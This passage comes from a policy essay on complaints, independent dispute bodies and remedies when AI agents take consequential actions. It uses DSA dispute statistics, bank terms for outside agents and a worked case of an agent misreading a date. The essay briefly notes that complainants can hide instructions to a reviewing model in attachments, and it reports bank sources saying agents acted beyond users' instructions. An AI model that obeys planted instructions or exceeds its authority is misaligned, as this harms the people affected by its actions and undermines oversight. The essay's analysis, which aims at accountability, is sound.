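An easier form also attracts more unfounded complaints. Under Article 23 of the DSA, platforms must, after a warning, stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The same applies to people who keep filing unfounded reports of illegal content. People suspended under this rule keep their accounts but lose the complaint route during the suspension.

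In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up what very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms imposed 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints and only 438 for unfounded reports. YouTube imposed 1,516,915 (92%) of the suspensions for unfounded complaints.

YouTube decided about 7 million complaints in those six months, so it imposed one suspension for every 4.6 complaints. The other platforms together imposed fewer than one for every 250. YouTube's users are surely not that much more abusive than everyone else's. YouTube may apply a much lower threshold for suspension or count something the others do not, but the published totals don't show which. A low threshold would be worrying because a person who has filed several hopeless complaints can still have a good one later.

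People would abuse an agent's complaints system in different ways. A rival could pose as a supplier and ask the company operating the agent to redirect a delivery, or use its own agent to send thousands of plausible objections. The company can limit this by linking each complaint to one action and merging duplicates. If a complainant asks for money or goods, staff can confirm the request through contact details the company already had. This stops most impostors and requires little proof from honest complainants.

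If someone keeps filing baseless complaints, the operator can warn them and then put their complaints at the back of the queue for a few months. Where the stakes are high, it should not refuse their complaints outright. A supplier who has filed five baseless complaints about late payment may still lose 4,000 euros to a misread date, and reviewing a sixth complaint takes only a few minutes.

### People and AI as reviewers

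Under the DSA, platforms may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", but they may still use software to sort complaints, gather the evidence and propose an answer. The wording does not settle how much a person must do. The ban applies to the decisions themselves, which suggests that each one needs some human input, though a looser reading would allow qualified staff to supervise a system that rules on thousands of complaints an hour. Ströbele Romero reports that Meta apparently automates the handling of complaints as well as the original moderation, and that this may be one reason for its many unjustified account bans.

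There is a good case for AI reviewers. A supplier with perishable goods is better off with a reasonable answer in two minutes than an excellent one days later. An AI model can also read a 300-step log in full, at night and in the supplier's language, while a tired employee will not. It may also read the log better, as the best model did in Dai and colleagues' test with altered logs.

A fast review does not help if it repeats the original mistake. If a model misreads "09/06/2026" as 6 September when it buys goods, the model that reviews the complaint may do the same, particularly if the operator uses one model for both jobs. A complainant can also hide instructions to the reviewing model in an attachment. A model can usually work only with the file it is given, whereas an employee can phone the warehouse and has the standing to tell the buyer that the cancellation was wrong.

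These objections apply most strongly to automated refusals. If an AI reviewer wrongly accepts a complaint about a 40-euro order, the company loses 40 euros, but if it wrongly rejects the complaint, the loss falls on someone who never chose to deal with an agent. So an operator not covered by the DSA could let software accept complaints up to a set value, provided that only the operator bears the loss, and require a person to decide every refusal. This condition matters because accepting one person's complaint can hurt someone else. For example, reinstating a rejected job applicant may displace the one who got the interview.

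The person reviewing a complaint must be able to reach a different result from the software. A reviewer who is shown draft refusals and has 30 seconds to approve each one will approve nearly all of them. The operator can instead show the reviewer the complaint and source documents first, and the software's proposal only after the reviewer has recorded their own view. It can also mix in old complaints whose correct outcome it knows, and count how many the reviewers get wrong.

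### How many reviewers an operator needs

Suppose an operator's agents take one million consequential actions a day, people challenge 0.5% of them, and each review takes 15 minutes. The operator would then have 5,000 challenges a day to review, which would take 1,250 hours.

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on complaints, 220 days a year, provides 1,320 hours a year. The operator needs 456,250 hours, so it has to employ about 350 reviewers. At 60,000 euros each, they cost 21 million euros a year, or just under six cents per action. The operator can easily afford that for an agent that handles 4,000-euro orders, but not for one that sends delivery dates, which is a further reason to reserve the full route for actions with serious consequences.

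The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. The table shows the hours of review needed each day.

| Share challenged | Challenges a day | 5 minutes each | 15 minutes each | 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 | 250 | 750 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 417 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 2,917 | 8,750 | 26,250 |

The 3.5% in the bottom row is roughly the share of Anthropic's account bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. People would probably contest a smaller share of agents' actions in general, because losing an account matters more to most people than a changed delivery slot. But clear notices and an easy complaint form will raise the share. An operator can always cut its review costs by making its notices vaguer, so a low number of complaints is not evidence that its decisions are good.

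Platforms work on an even larger scale. By Maynard's count, TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, or about 84,000 a day. On the assumptions above, it would need about 5,800 reviewers if each complaint took 15 minutes, and fewer than 400 if each took one minute. A reviewer may be able to recheck a short video in one minute, but would need longer to trace an agent's work from a one-sentence instruction through a mailbox to a cancelled order.

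Software can reduce reviewers' work without deciding the hard cases. If it accepts 1,500 of the 5,000 daily complaints under the value limit, and saves reviewers six minutes on each of the others by assembling the file, daily review time falls from 1,250 hours to 525. Complaints about agents will come in bursts, because a faulty update can produce the same mistake thousands of times in a morning, so the operator should keep some of the saved hours as spare capacity.

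Suppose the operator can handle 5,500 complaints a day, 10% more than it normally receives, and a bad update doubles the normal volume for three days. The backlog reaches 13,500. Someone who complains at the end of the third day waits about two and a half days for a reviewer, and the backlog takes another 27 days to clear. The operator should therefore review complaints in order of when their remedies expire. A dispute over goods that ship at 14:00 goes ahead of one over an invoice due next month, even if the invoice dispute arrived first.

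### From the complaint to a ruling

Fifteen minutes is enough to review the cancelled order. The reviewer opens the action record and compares the agent's reading of the date with the supplier's earlier confirmations, which put the day first. If doubt remains, the reviewer can settle it by calling the supplier.

The reviewer should be someone other than the buyer, who wrote the instruction and may not want to admit that it was careless. The reviewer also needs permission to change the order. Operators easily get this wrong, because the customer service staff who answer the phone seldom have that permission. The company would need to authorise its disputes desk to reinstate orders of up to 5,000 euros, the same limit as the agent's.

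The DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner but sets no number of days. Rules for agents can be stricter by tying the deadline to the harm. They can require a decision while someone can still undo the action, or within a fixed number of days if it is too late to undo it. The reply should answer the supplier's actual argument, state what the company will now do and by when, and explain where to take the dispute if the supplier disagrees. The reviewer enters the outcome in record PA-000417, in the field left blank on the morning of 8 June.

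## Providing independent review outside the company

If the company's disputes desk rejects the supplier's complaint, the supplier may suspect that the desk is protecting its employer. The supplier could sue, but a lawyer could easily cost more than the 4,000 euros at stake. Under the DSA, platform users can also take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body.

### How a dispute body handles a case

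Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, hears disputes about several large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and, more recently, Google Maps. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes the procedure. A user fills in a short online form, free of charge. Staff check that the dispute is eligible, meaning that the centre covers the subject and has enough information to proceed. It doesn't take cases about hacked accounts or copyright, for example. The centre then asks the platform for the disputed post or, if the dispute is about a suspended account, for the last post that led to the suspension.

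The platform has 30 days to send the centre the material. If it does, reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. If it doesn't, and the complaint is about a post that is still online, reviewers can look at the post through the user's link. Otherwise the centre may make a default decision, ruling for the complainant because the platform did not supply the material. The centre tells both sides the result and asks the platform whether it will comply. Decisions took 65 days on average.

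Before ruling on a dispute, User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Eder and colleagues report that 35.8% of the body's completed cases ended at this stage, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. An agent's operator should get the same chance to reconsider, with a deadline of a few days so that this step doesn't become a second internal complaint.

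Few people use these bodies. The Appeals Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and User Rights reported 8,749 for 2025. Together they receive roughly 16,000 disputes every six months, about half of them ineligible, while TikTok alone decides millions of internal complaints in that time. Use is growing. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes for the year to September 2026. But platforms often make the option hard to find. When TikTok rejected people's reports in August 2025, it mentioned dispute bodies in very small grey text at the bottom of the screen. An operator should name and link to the dispute body in every rejection it sends.

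### Why the same rulings give both 88% and 59%

The Appeals Centre made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 9,092 of the 10,285 decisions (88%), but 7,378 of those wins were defaults, which go to the user when the platform doesn't send the material. Reviewers saw the content in the other 2,907 cases, where they agreed with the platform in 1,193 and disagreed in 1,714 (59%). The 88% therefore mostly measures how often platforms failed to cooperate, and it would rise towards 100% if they stopped sending material, even if their moderation hadn't changed.

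User Rights has the same problem. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in only 72.1% of those that involved a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, it made 66% of its decisions on the basis that information was missing, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant.

Even when the Appeals Centre reviews the content itself, the share of decisions against platforms varies considerably. It rose to 74% of nearly 5,000 such decisions in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The centre had recently begun to take scam cases, and it found against platforms in 86% of more than 1,000 of them. Without those cases the share would still be about 71%, so they explain little of the rise. Because people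 choose which disputes to bring, none of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole.

### Why so few suspensions could be reviewed

More than 5,000 of the eligible disputes were about suspended accounts, but by the end of March 2026 the Appeals Centre had been able to review fewer than 150 of them. In most cases the platform did not send the post that had led to the suspension. Some platforms said they could not find it, although the user had given the details the platforms had agreed were sufficient. Others sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

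Platforms also argue that dispute bodies have no power to hear many of these cases, because Article 21 covers decisions about information that users provide and the accounts were suspended for behaviour. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from ten certified bodies, accepts this argument when the suspension was for phishing or for logging in from a blocked device. It rejects the argument when someone was suspended after several forbidden posts, because each strike came from a post. The paper reproduces standard replies in which a platform calls a dispute out of scope without identifying the post, the exact rule or the evidence. A dispute body cannot tell from such a reply whether the user was suspended for posts or for other behaviour.

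YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe nothing in the centre's first ten months, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, 16 of them by following the user's link. In a reply carried by Columbia Gorge News, a YouTube spokesperson said that the centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing user data. The concern is legitimate, since a platform remains responsible for personal data it decides to share. The two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement, but in the year to September 2026 the centre received only two of the more than 850 items it requested from Google, YouTube's owner. Some of those requests may predate the agreement, but privacy is unlikely to explain all the rest.

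An agent's operator could likewise say that it can't find the action, that the agent's conduct was not a decision, or that the log contains other people's data.

Reference numbers deal with the first argument. Meta lets users generate a number to give to a dispute body, and in many cases Meta's system then finds the post and sends it to that body automatically. In Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for November 2024 to August 2025, disputes about Facebook took 57 days on average, compared with 118 for TikTok, which had no such number and searched by hand. The platforms differ in other ways, so the reference number probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

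For the second argument, the rules can require an operator to state specific facts whenever it claims that a case is out of scope. Before the first case arrives, the operator and the dispute body can sign an agreement on sharing other people's data.

Operators might also borrow a fourth argument, that the matter is already over. In one ODS Network example, a platform removed a post about an election candidate on 26 November and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. It then refused to take part in the dispute because the restriction had ended. By that reasoning, a company could refuse to discuss a cancelled order once the goods had spoiled. People affected by an action should have a right to a review whether or not its effects continue.

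### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

A dispute body's rulings are not binding, so a user can win a case and still get no remedy. Eder and colleagues give two measures of platforms' compliance, both from User Rights. Two of the paper's five authors work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice.

Platforms ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases overall, with rates near 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms.

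The first measure includes cases that the platform won, because its decision then stands as recommended. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a platform corrects 20 decisions early, wins 30 cases and loses 50, then carries out 10 of the 50 rulings against it. It scores 60% on the first measure and 30% on the second, although it obeyed only one in five adverse rulings. Operators of agents should have to publish the share of adverse rulings they obey, because those are the rulings they would most like to ignore.

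The compliance figure also has to count rulings that the platform hasn't answered as not carried out. By the end of August 2025, Meta had carried out around 100 of the Appeals Centre's rulings against it, about half of those it had responded to. But the centre's figures imply that it had made about 1,000 rulings against Facebook and Instagram by then, so Meta had carried out about a tenth of the total. Many of the rulings were only weeks old, and Meta may have carried out more of them later.

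Hughes (2026), who runs the Appeals Centre, argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that non-binding rulings still matter because they reveal repeated mistakes and make platforms reconsider their decisions. In one example, three organisations in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium brought more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up, and the centre found against the platforms in 68% of them. These rulings are useful evidence for a regulator, but the centre knew of only a handful of cases in which the platform had then complied, so most of the posts stayed online. A supplier that has lost 4,000 euros would also want a remedy, which a non-binding ruling does not guarantee.

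### The case for default decisions and the case against them

Without default decisions, a platform could stop any review by not answering. Platforms have most of the evidence, so if complainants had to prove their case without it, the platforms that disclosed least would win most often. The ODS Network argues that a platform's unjustified refusal to take part can't take away the user's right to a review. A default decision at least ends the case and gives the user something to show a court.

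A default decision doesn't establish whether the platform was wrong. The Appeals Centre overturned about 35% of the suspensions it could review. If the suspensions it couldn't review were similar, most of its default decisions on suspensions favoured people whose accounts the platform had rightly suspended. Platforms may have sent material mainly in their strongest cases, so the real share of wrongful suspensions could be higher, but nobody outside the platforms can find out.

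Default decisions have not made platforms more cooperative. They made up 52% of the Appeals Centre's decisions in its first report and 72% in its second, partly because the centre had begun to accept suspension disputes. Every week, the centre hears from users who are frustrated that their case was never reviewed, even though the ruling was in their favour.

Another approach is to penalise companies that don't respond. BEUC's *key points on Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2025), from the European consumer organisation, supports a European Parliament proposal that would give traders 15 working days to respond in disputes with consumers and penalise those that don't. Dispute bodies would also give the authorities the names of traders that systematically and unduly refuse to comply with outcomes. A penalty gives a company a reason to respond but doesn't help the person whose case the company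 ignored.

For agents, the best rule combines the two. An operator that doesn't respond pays a penalty, and the dispute body decides the case on the complainant's evidence. If the operator should have recorded a fact but doesn't produce the record, the body assumes the fact would have hurt the operator's case. The complainant's documents will often be enough for a proper finding. If they aren't, the body makes a default decision and counts it separately in its statistics.

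A default decision should also penalize only the operator. If an agent rejected a job applicant and the operator doesn't respond, the review body can award money or order a new assessment. It shouldn't recommend dismissing the person who got the job, who wasn't responsible for the operator's failure to respond.

### Paying for the body and certifying it

How dispute bodies earn money affects which cases they take. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) traces the DSA's scheme to a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and adding a dispute body made the provider's decisions more accurate. However, the dispute body's rulings were binding, and complainants paid a noticeable fee. If the complainant won, the provider refunded the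 fee and paid the dispute body.

The final law dropped the binding rulings, because of fears that they would privatise the courts, and made the user's fee nominal and optional. Competition then removed the fee, because users choose the body that hears their dispute and a body that charges them loses cases to one that doesn't. The Appeals Centre announced a fee of five euros but never charged it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about ten euros in March 2026. All eleven certified bodies are now free for users. Sullivan and colleagues write that platforms pay even when they win, but Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a body that opened in September, says platforms pay for decisions against them.

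Sullivan and colleagues work within the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an initiative of large technology companies. MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and TikTok warned through the same partnership of abuse and rising costs. These companies have an obvious interest in paying less, but a body that complainants choose and that earns a fee per decision does have a financial reason to accept many cases and please the people who bring them. The Appeals Centre's figures don't suggest that it has acted on this incentive, since it sided with the platform in 41% of the cases it reviewed.

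A scheme for agents can remove the temptation. Operators would pay a levy into a common fund in proportion to the number of consequential actions their agents take. The fund would pay dispute bodies the same amount for a case whoever wins, and would assign cases in rotation among those with the right expertise. An operator that loses or doesn't respond would repay the fund for the case, so the dispute body would gain nothing from ruling against it. Complainants would pay nothing unless they had already brought several baseless disputes, in which case they would pay a deposit that would be refunded if they won.

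Someone also has to check that a dispute body is independent, which national regulators do under the DSA. In Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* lists impartiality, expertise and financial independence from both platforms and users among the conditions a body must meet. A body reviewing the actions of AI agents would need staff who can read an agent's log. It would also need access to people who know the trade involved, since few moderation experts would know whether a purchasing department normally phones before it cancels perishable goods.

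Until a law gives a regulator this job, an operator can publicly promise to accept the rulings of a named body in disputes with anyone its agents affect. A clause in its user terms would not be enough, because the supplier never agrees to them.

For the same reason, the dispute body should check the cancellation against the terms of the order as well as the company's own rules. Platform users accept the platform's policies when they open an account, but the supplier never accepted the company's rule about late goods, so the agent could apply that rule correctly and still break the contract.

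### What the operator must hand over, and when

The ODS Network and the platforms' partnership are negotiating a list of what a platform must send for each type of dispute without being asked. They want it to cover at least 80% of cases. The dispute bodies would always get the relevant times, the identifier, the grounds for the decision and the unaltered original post. They also want the post's context, which they define as what the user saw. If a user reported a comment, for example, the context would include the thread around it and the video people were commenting on.

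In a dispute about an agent, the reviewer needs to know what the agent saw as well. For the cancelled order, the operator should send:

- the action record and the messages between the company and the supplier
- the order confirmation as it arrived
- the buyer's instruction, the purchasing rule and any approval, with the approval taken from the separate server
- a list of everything else the agent opened during the task.

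The reviewer can then ask for any item on the list after explaining why it matters. The operator shouldn't decide what is relevant, because it is a party to the dispute.

Platforms get 30 days partly because they may have to search for the material. An agent's software writes the action record when the agent acts, so exporting it takes minutes, and five working days is enough. The duty to keep the action record until a dispute closes should also cover everything else the agent opened during the task.

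Some of this material will be confidential. The operator can mark trade secrets and other people's data. The supplier then gets a version without them, while the reviewer sees everything under a duty of secrecy. For example, if the company says it chose a rival because the rival's bid was cheaper, the reviewer can compare the bids and tell the supplier whether that is true without revealing the price. But the reviewer shouldn't decide a case on a fact the supplier has had no chance to answer, so the supplier must at least learn what the fact is about.

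The ODS Network argues that data protection law already allows platforms to share personal data with dispute bodies, either because the DSA obliges them to cooperate or because they have a legitimate interest in sharing it. No equivalent of Article 21 obliges an agent's operator to cooperate, so an operator that joins a scheme voluntarily would probably have to rely on legitimate interest.

### Whether the rulings should bind

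Meta's 13% is a strong argument for binding rulings. The main argument against them is that they would give the work of courts to private bodies, which is most serious in disputes about what people may say in public. A dispute over a 4,000-euro order doesn't raise that problem, and businesses often agree to let a private arbitrator settle such disputes.

A workable rule would require the operator to pay awards up to a fixed amount, say 10,000 euros, while leaving the complainant free to go to court. For larger awards and for remedies other than money, the operator would have 14 days to comply or explain its refusal in writing, and the dispute body would publish the explanation. The body should then ask complainants whether they received the remedy, because the Appeals Centre relies on platforms for this information and often doesn't get it.

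The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which the European Commission commissioned from outside researchers and published on 13 November 2026, examines much the same weak points: eligibility, information exchange, telling users about the option, fees, and compliance with rulings. It concludes that the system is running but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures and cooperation in good faith. An agent operator that wants to avoid paying has no more reason to cooperate than a platform does, so a scheme for agents should rely on good faith as little as possible.

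### The supplier's dispute with and without the record

Suppose the company sent the supplier the vague notice about "current purchasing requirements", and its disputes desk replied only that the cancellation followed company policy. The goods have spoiled. On Monday 15 June 2026 the supplier brings the case to the dispute body, quotes PA-000417 and attaches the order confirmation, the notice and the desk's reply. The company has until 22 June to send its material.

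In the first version, it does so on 19 June. The reviewer sees that the company's rule covers goods due after 11 June, and that the agent took "09/06/2026" to mean 6 September. The company now argues that the supplier should have written the date more clearly. But the list of what the agent opened includes an earlier confirmation from the same supplier, dated 23/04/2026. There is no 23rd month, so the agent had evidence that this supplier puts the day first. On 26 June the reviewer rules that the rule did not apply and that the company must cover the loss. The reviewer also identifies the date format as the cause, so the company knows what to look for in its other cancellations.

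If the supplier's earlier confirmations had put the month first, the agent's reading of the date would have been reasonable, and the company could have won with the record as its best defence.

In the second version, the company doesn't answer. The dispute body sends a reminder, waits two more working days and decides using only the supplier's documents.

| Question | With the record | Without it |
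|---|---|---|
| When were the goods due? | 9 June | 9 June, from the supplier's own confirmations |
| Why did the company cancel? | The agent misread the date | Unknown |
| Did an employee see the cancellation first? | No | Unknown |
| Could the company have had a valid reason? | It recorded none that applied | Possibly, but it gave none |
| Type of ruling | For the supplier, after review | For the supplier, by default |

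The company should have recorded its reason, so the dispute body assumes it had no valid one. The supplier gets the same award, which is binding because it is under the 10,000-euro limit. The company also pays the penalty for silence. But nobody outside the company has learned about the date format, and the agent may misread the next supplier's confirmation too.

In this second version, if the company had clearly told the supplier on 8 June how the agent read the date, the reviewer could have compared that notice with the order confirmation and found the mistake without the company's help.

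Under the current rules for platforms, the supplier would also have won by default. The company could then have ignored the ruling, and the supplier would again have had to decide whether 4,000 euros was worth a lawsuit.

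## Reversing an agent's action or compensating for it

A platform that loses a dispute over a removed video can usually restore it, although the people who would have watched it that week may never return. Many agent actions can't be reversed because someone has already read the email, spent the money or thrown away the spoiled goods. Designers of remedies for agent actions therefore need to determine what the operator can restore, for how long, and what it must pay for.

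### Five remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention before the action takes effect | A control point the agent can't avoid, and a check of the facts | The check confirms only who is asking, or the approver has stopped reading |
| Cancellation within a time window | A system that keeps the action pending, and an affected person who knows about it | The window closes before anyone reads the notice |
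| Technical rollback | A copy of the earlier state and a list of later changes | Effects outside the system remain |
| Correction sent to everyone who received the error | A complete list of recipients | Recipients have passed the error on or acted on it |
| Compensation | Someone who can pay, and a way to measure the loss | Money is a poor substitute for a reputation or a job |

A cancellation window helps only while the affected person knows about it. The supplier could not use the nearly five hours it had before loading began, because nobody there had seen the cancellation.

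Rollback, the remedy engineers tend to think of first, can look more complete than it is. Suppose an agent overwrites a shared price list at 10:00 with prices that are 10% too low, and an employee restores the old file at 11:00. The prices are now correct, but in that hour the company's web shop sent 60 customers quotes based on the wrong ones, and 12 accepted. Restoring the old file also erased the delivery charges a colleague had entered at 10:30. The company needed a list of everything that had read the file since 10:00, and a way to reverse the agent's edits without touching anyone else's.

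An agent's action is harder to reverse when it takes place in someone else's system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation's control, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no common authority. The operator has less control in each successive setting. A company can restore its own files, but to reinstate an order in a supplier's system, it needs a function that the supplier has agreed to provide. On a website run by a stranger, it can only ask the owner to reverse the action. The operator should find out which setting applies before it lets the agent act.

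Undoing an action is a new action with its own risks. If the buyer has already ordered replacement goods, reinstating the first order will bring two deliveries. Before the action is undone, someone other than the agent that made the mistake should check what has happened since.

A correction should go to everyone who received the error and, as a rule, to nobody else. If an agent wrongly tells three colleagues that a supplier is insolvent, correcting this in a company-wide email would spread the rumour to people who had never heard it.

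### Reversing a payment

Payments have the most developed remedies. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from many kinds of unauthorised transfer. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, says this protection gave people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments.

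The protection covers only unauthorised transfers. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, which implements the act, a customer who lends a friend a bank card to buy groceries is fully liable if the friend also buys a television, unless the customer had already told the bank to block the friend. According to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on the banks' new terms, the interpretation gives relatives and colleagues as examples and doesn't mention AI agents. No court or regulator seems to have applied it to an agent. If a court treated an agent like the friend, a customer whose agent sent money to the wrong place overnight would bear the whole loss, because they would have had no chance to tell the bank to block the agent.

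Card payments have a further remedy, the chargeback. The cardholder disputes a payment with the bank that issued the card, and if the bank agrees, it returns the money and reclaims it from the merchant's side. The merchant can respond with evidence, such as a delivery receipt. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the big card networks voluntarily went beyond federal law by adding chargeback rights and zero liability for unauthorised payments, and that merchant fees fund these protections.

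Chargebacks suit some agent mistakes much better than others. Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. If the laptop never arrives, the shopper can dispute the charge as usual. If the agent spends $900 on a laptop that arrives exactly as described, the merchant has done nothing wrong, and a chargeback would refund the shopper at the merchant's expense. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that the grounds for a dispute also differ between credit and debit cards. An agent that chooses which card to use therefore also determines which of these grounds are available to the shopper.

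An agent may choose a payment method that offers no remedy at all. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may pay through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value), which may lack the card networks' protections. The warning is sound, although the association's members earn money from cards. An operator can address this risk by requiring its agent to use a reversible method for any payment above a set amount.

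Even within one bank, whether a customer can cancel depends on the type of transaction. PNC's *Digital Services Agreement* (2025), which predates the bank's terms on AI agents, gives customers a right to cancel some payments and transfers but not an advance from a credit account.

### What banks tell customers about agents

In October 2026 several large US banks restricted outside agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let them log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can still give some data-sharing services read-only access. In November Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement for customers who give an agent access anyway. It sets these terms:

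- Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer.
- If the login details the customer gave the agent leak, Citi also treats whatever other people or agents do with them as authorised.
- Citi has no duty to investigate, even if the agent's actions conflict with the customer's instructions.
- The customer is responsible if the agent misreads an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".
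- The customer has to monitor the agent, and Citi can block it without notice.

None of this applies to AI tools that Citi itself provides.

PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and the same week Citizens warned customers by email that they are responsible for everything an AI assistant does. 송 reports that both banks refuse responsibility for outside agents that customers let into their accounts. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, treat an agent's transactions as authorised even if the customer did not want or intend them. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the banks won't reverse transactions made by automated assistants, even mistaken ones.

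The official interpretation of Regulation E gives some support to Citi's position on agents that exceed their authority. It gives much less support to the clause on leaked login details, because the customer did not give access to a hacker who steals a password from the agent's maker.

Two older-looking parts of Citi's agreement matter just as much in disputing an agent's payment. Citi may phone the customer or ask for a code before making a transfer, but this check is "not intended to detect errors in the content of your instructions". If an agent picked the wrong payee, the customer could enter the code and approve the mistake. Citi also treats its own records of who accessed the account as conclusive unless there is substantial evidence against them. A customer would probably have to get that evidence from the company that runs the agent.

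Banks give several reasons for their caution. Citi's spokesperson said the bank wants customers to understand the risks of sharing their login details. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who said agents had acted independently of users' instructions. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports a warning from a coalition of global banks that shopping agents could expose card details. Banks also have a commercial motive, because an agent could move a customer's idle deposits to a competitor that pays more interest.

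Consumer advocates start from the concern that agents can do more than anyone takes responsibility for. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* describes agents in general as getting "more data, more trust, more access, and even less responsibility". At the panel that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators had also begun examining whether the banks' terms are unfair to customers.

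As the banks say, they often can't see what the customer told the agent. That is a reason to make the agent's operator pay, since it can see the instructions and fix the software, while customers can only choose a different agent. The exemption for Citi's own tools makes security harder to accept as the whole explanation, although Citi can at least inspect and control those tools.

American Express is extending its purchase protection to payments that AI agents make and checking those payments against the customer's verified intent, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

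### Signed records of what the customer authorised

To check a payment against the customer's intent, a bank needs a record of that intent from a source other than the agent. The customer's phone can create this record by signing a short statement such as "one laptop, at most $500, before Friday". The agent sends the statement with its payment request, and the bank compares the two before it pays. The bank would decline a $900 laptop, so there would be nothing to dispute. If it paid anyway, the signed limit would show that the bank should bear the loss.

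The agent must not have access to the signing key, or it could write its own permissions. The signed statement can settle only the points it mentions. If the agent bought a $450 laptop that was far too heavy for a child, the payment would still pass the check. The Consumer Bankers Association describes permission for agent payments as given in advance and subject to conditions, but a broad goal leaves many of those conditions unstated.

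A signed record would not have stopped the agent from cancelling the supplier's order either. The cancellation was within the agent's 5,000-euro limit, so it would have passed the check despite the misread date.

### When to hold an action

An operator could prevent more mistakes by holding actions until someone has checked the facts, but it can't hold everything. A simple rule is to wait if

p × L > C

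where p is the probability that the action is a mistake, L is the loss that waiting would avoid, and C is the cost of the delay, including the check. If the company acts at once, it can expect an avoidable loss of p × L. If it waits, it pays C instead.

The table shows this calculation for the cancelled order and for 40 euros' worth of printer cartridges. The 2% error probability is an assumption. The employee's time costs 45 euros an hour, or 75 cents a minute, in line with the earlier estimate for reviewers.

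| | Cancelling the supplier's order | Buying printer cartridges |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 2% | 2% |
| Avoidable loss | 4,000 euros | 8 euros, the postage for a return |
| Expected avoidable loss | 80 euros | 0.16 euros |
| Cost of delay | 20 euros: a ten-minute call, plus a later start on finding other goods | 0.75 euros: one minute of the buyer's time |
| Decision | Hold | Buy |
| Error probability at which the decision changes | 0.5% | 9.4% |

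The expected loss in the second case is low mainly because the buyer can return the cartridges. If the shop did not accept returns, the avoidable loss would be the full 40 euros and the expected loss would be 80 cents, which is just enough to justify asking the buyer.

L has to include other people's losses. The supplier bears nearly all of the 4,000 euros, so a company that counted only its own losses might never hold a cancellation. A duty to compensate the supplier corrects this by making the supplier's loss the company's own. L also has to exclude losses from mistakes the check would miss, so it is zero if nobody checks anything during the hold. If a phone call to the supplier would expose nine mistakes in ten, the avoidable loss is 3,600 euros and the expected loss is 72, still well above 20.

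An operator can estimate losses more accurately by using different error probabilities for different actions. An agent can confuse the day and month only when both numbers are 12 or lower and they differ, as on 132 dates a year (36%). Suppose 36% of the agent's cancellations involve such a date and all its mistakes come from them. The error probability is then about 5.5% for those cancellations and zero for the rest. For a 4,000-euro order with a date like "09/06/2026", the expected loss rises to about 220 euros. The company can hold the cancellations with ambiguous dates and let the other 64% through.

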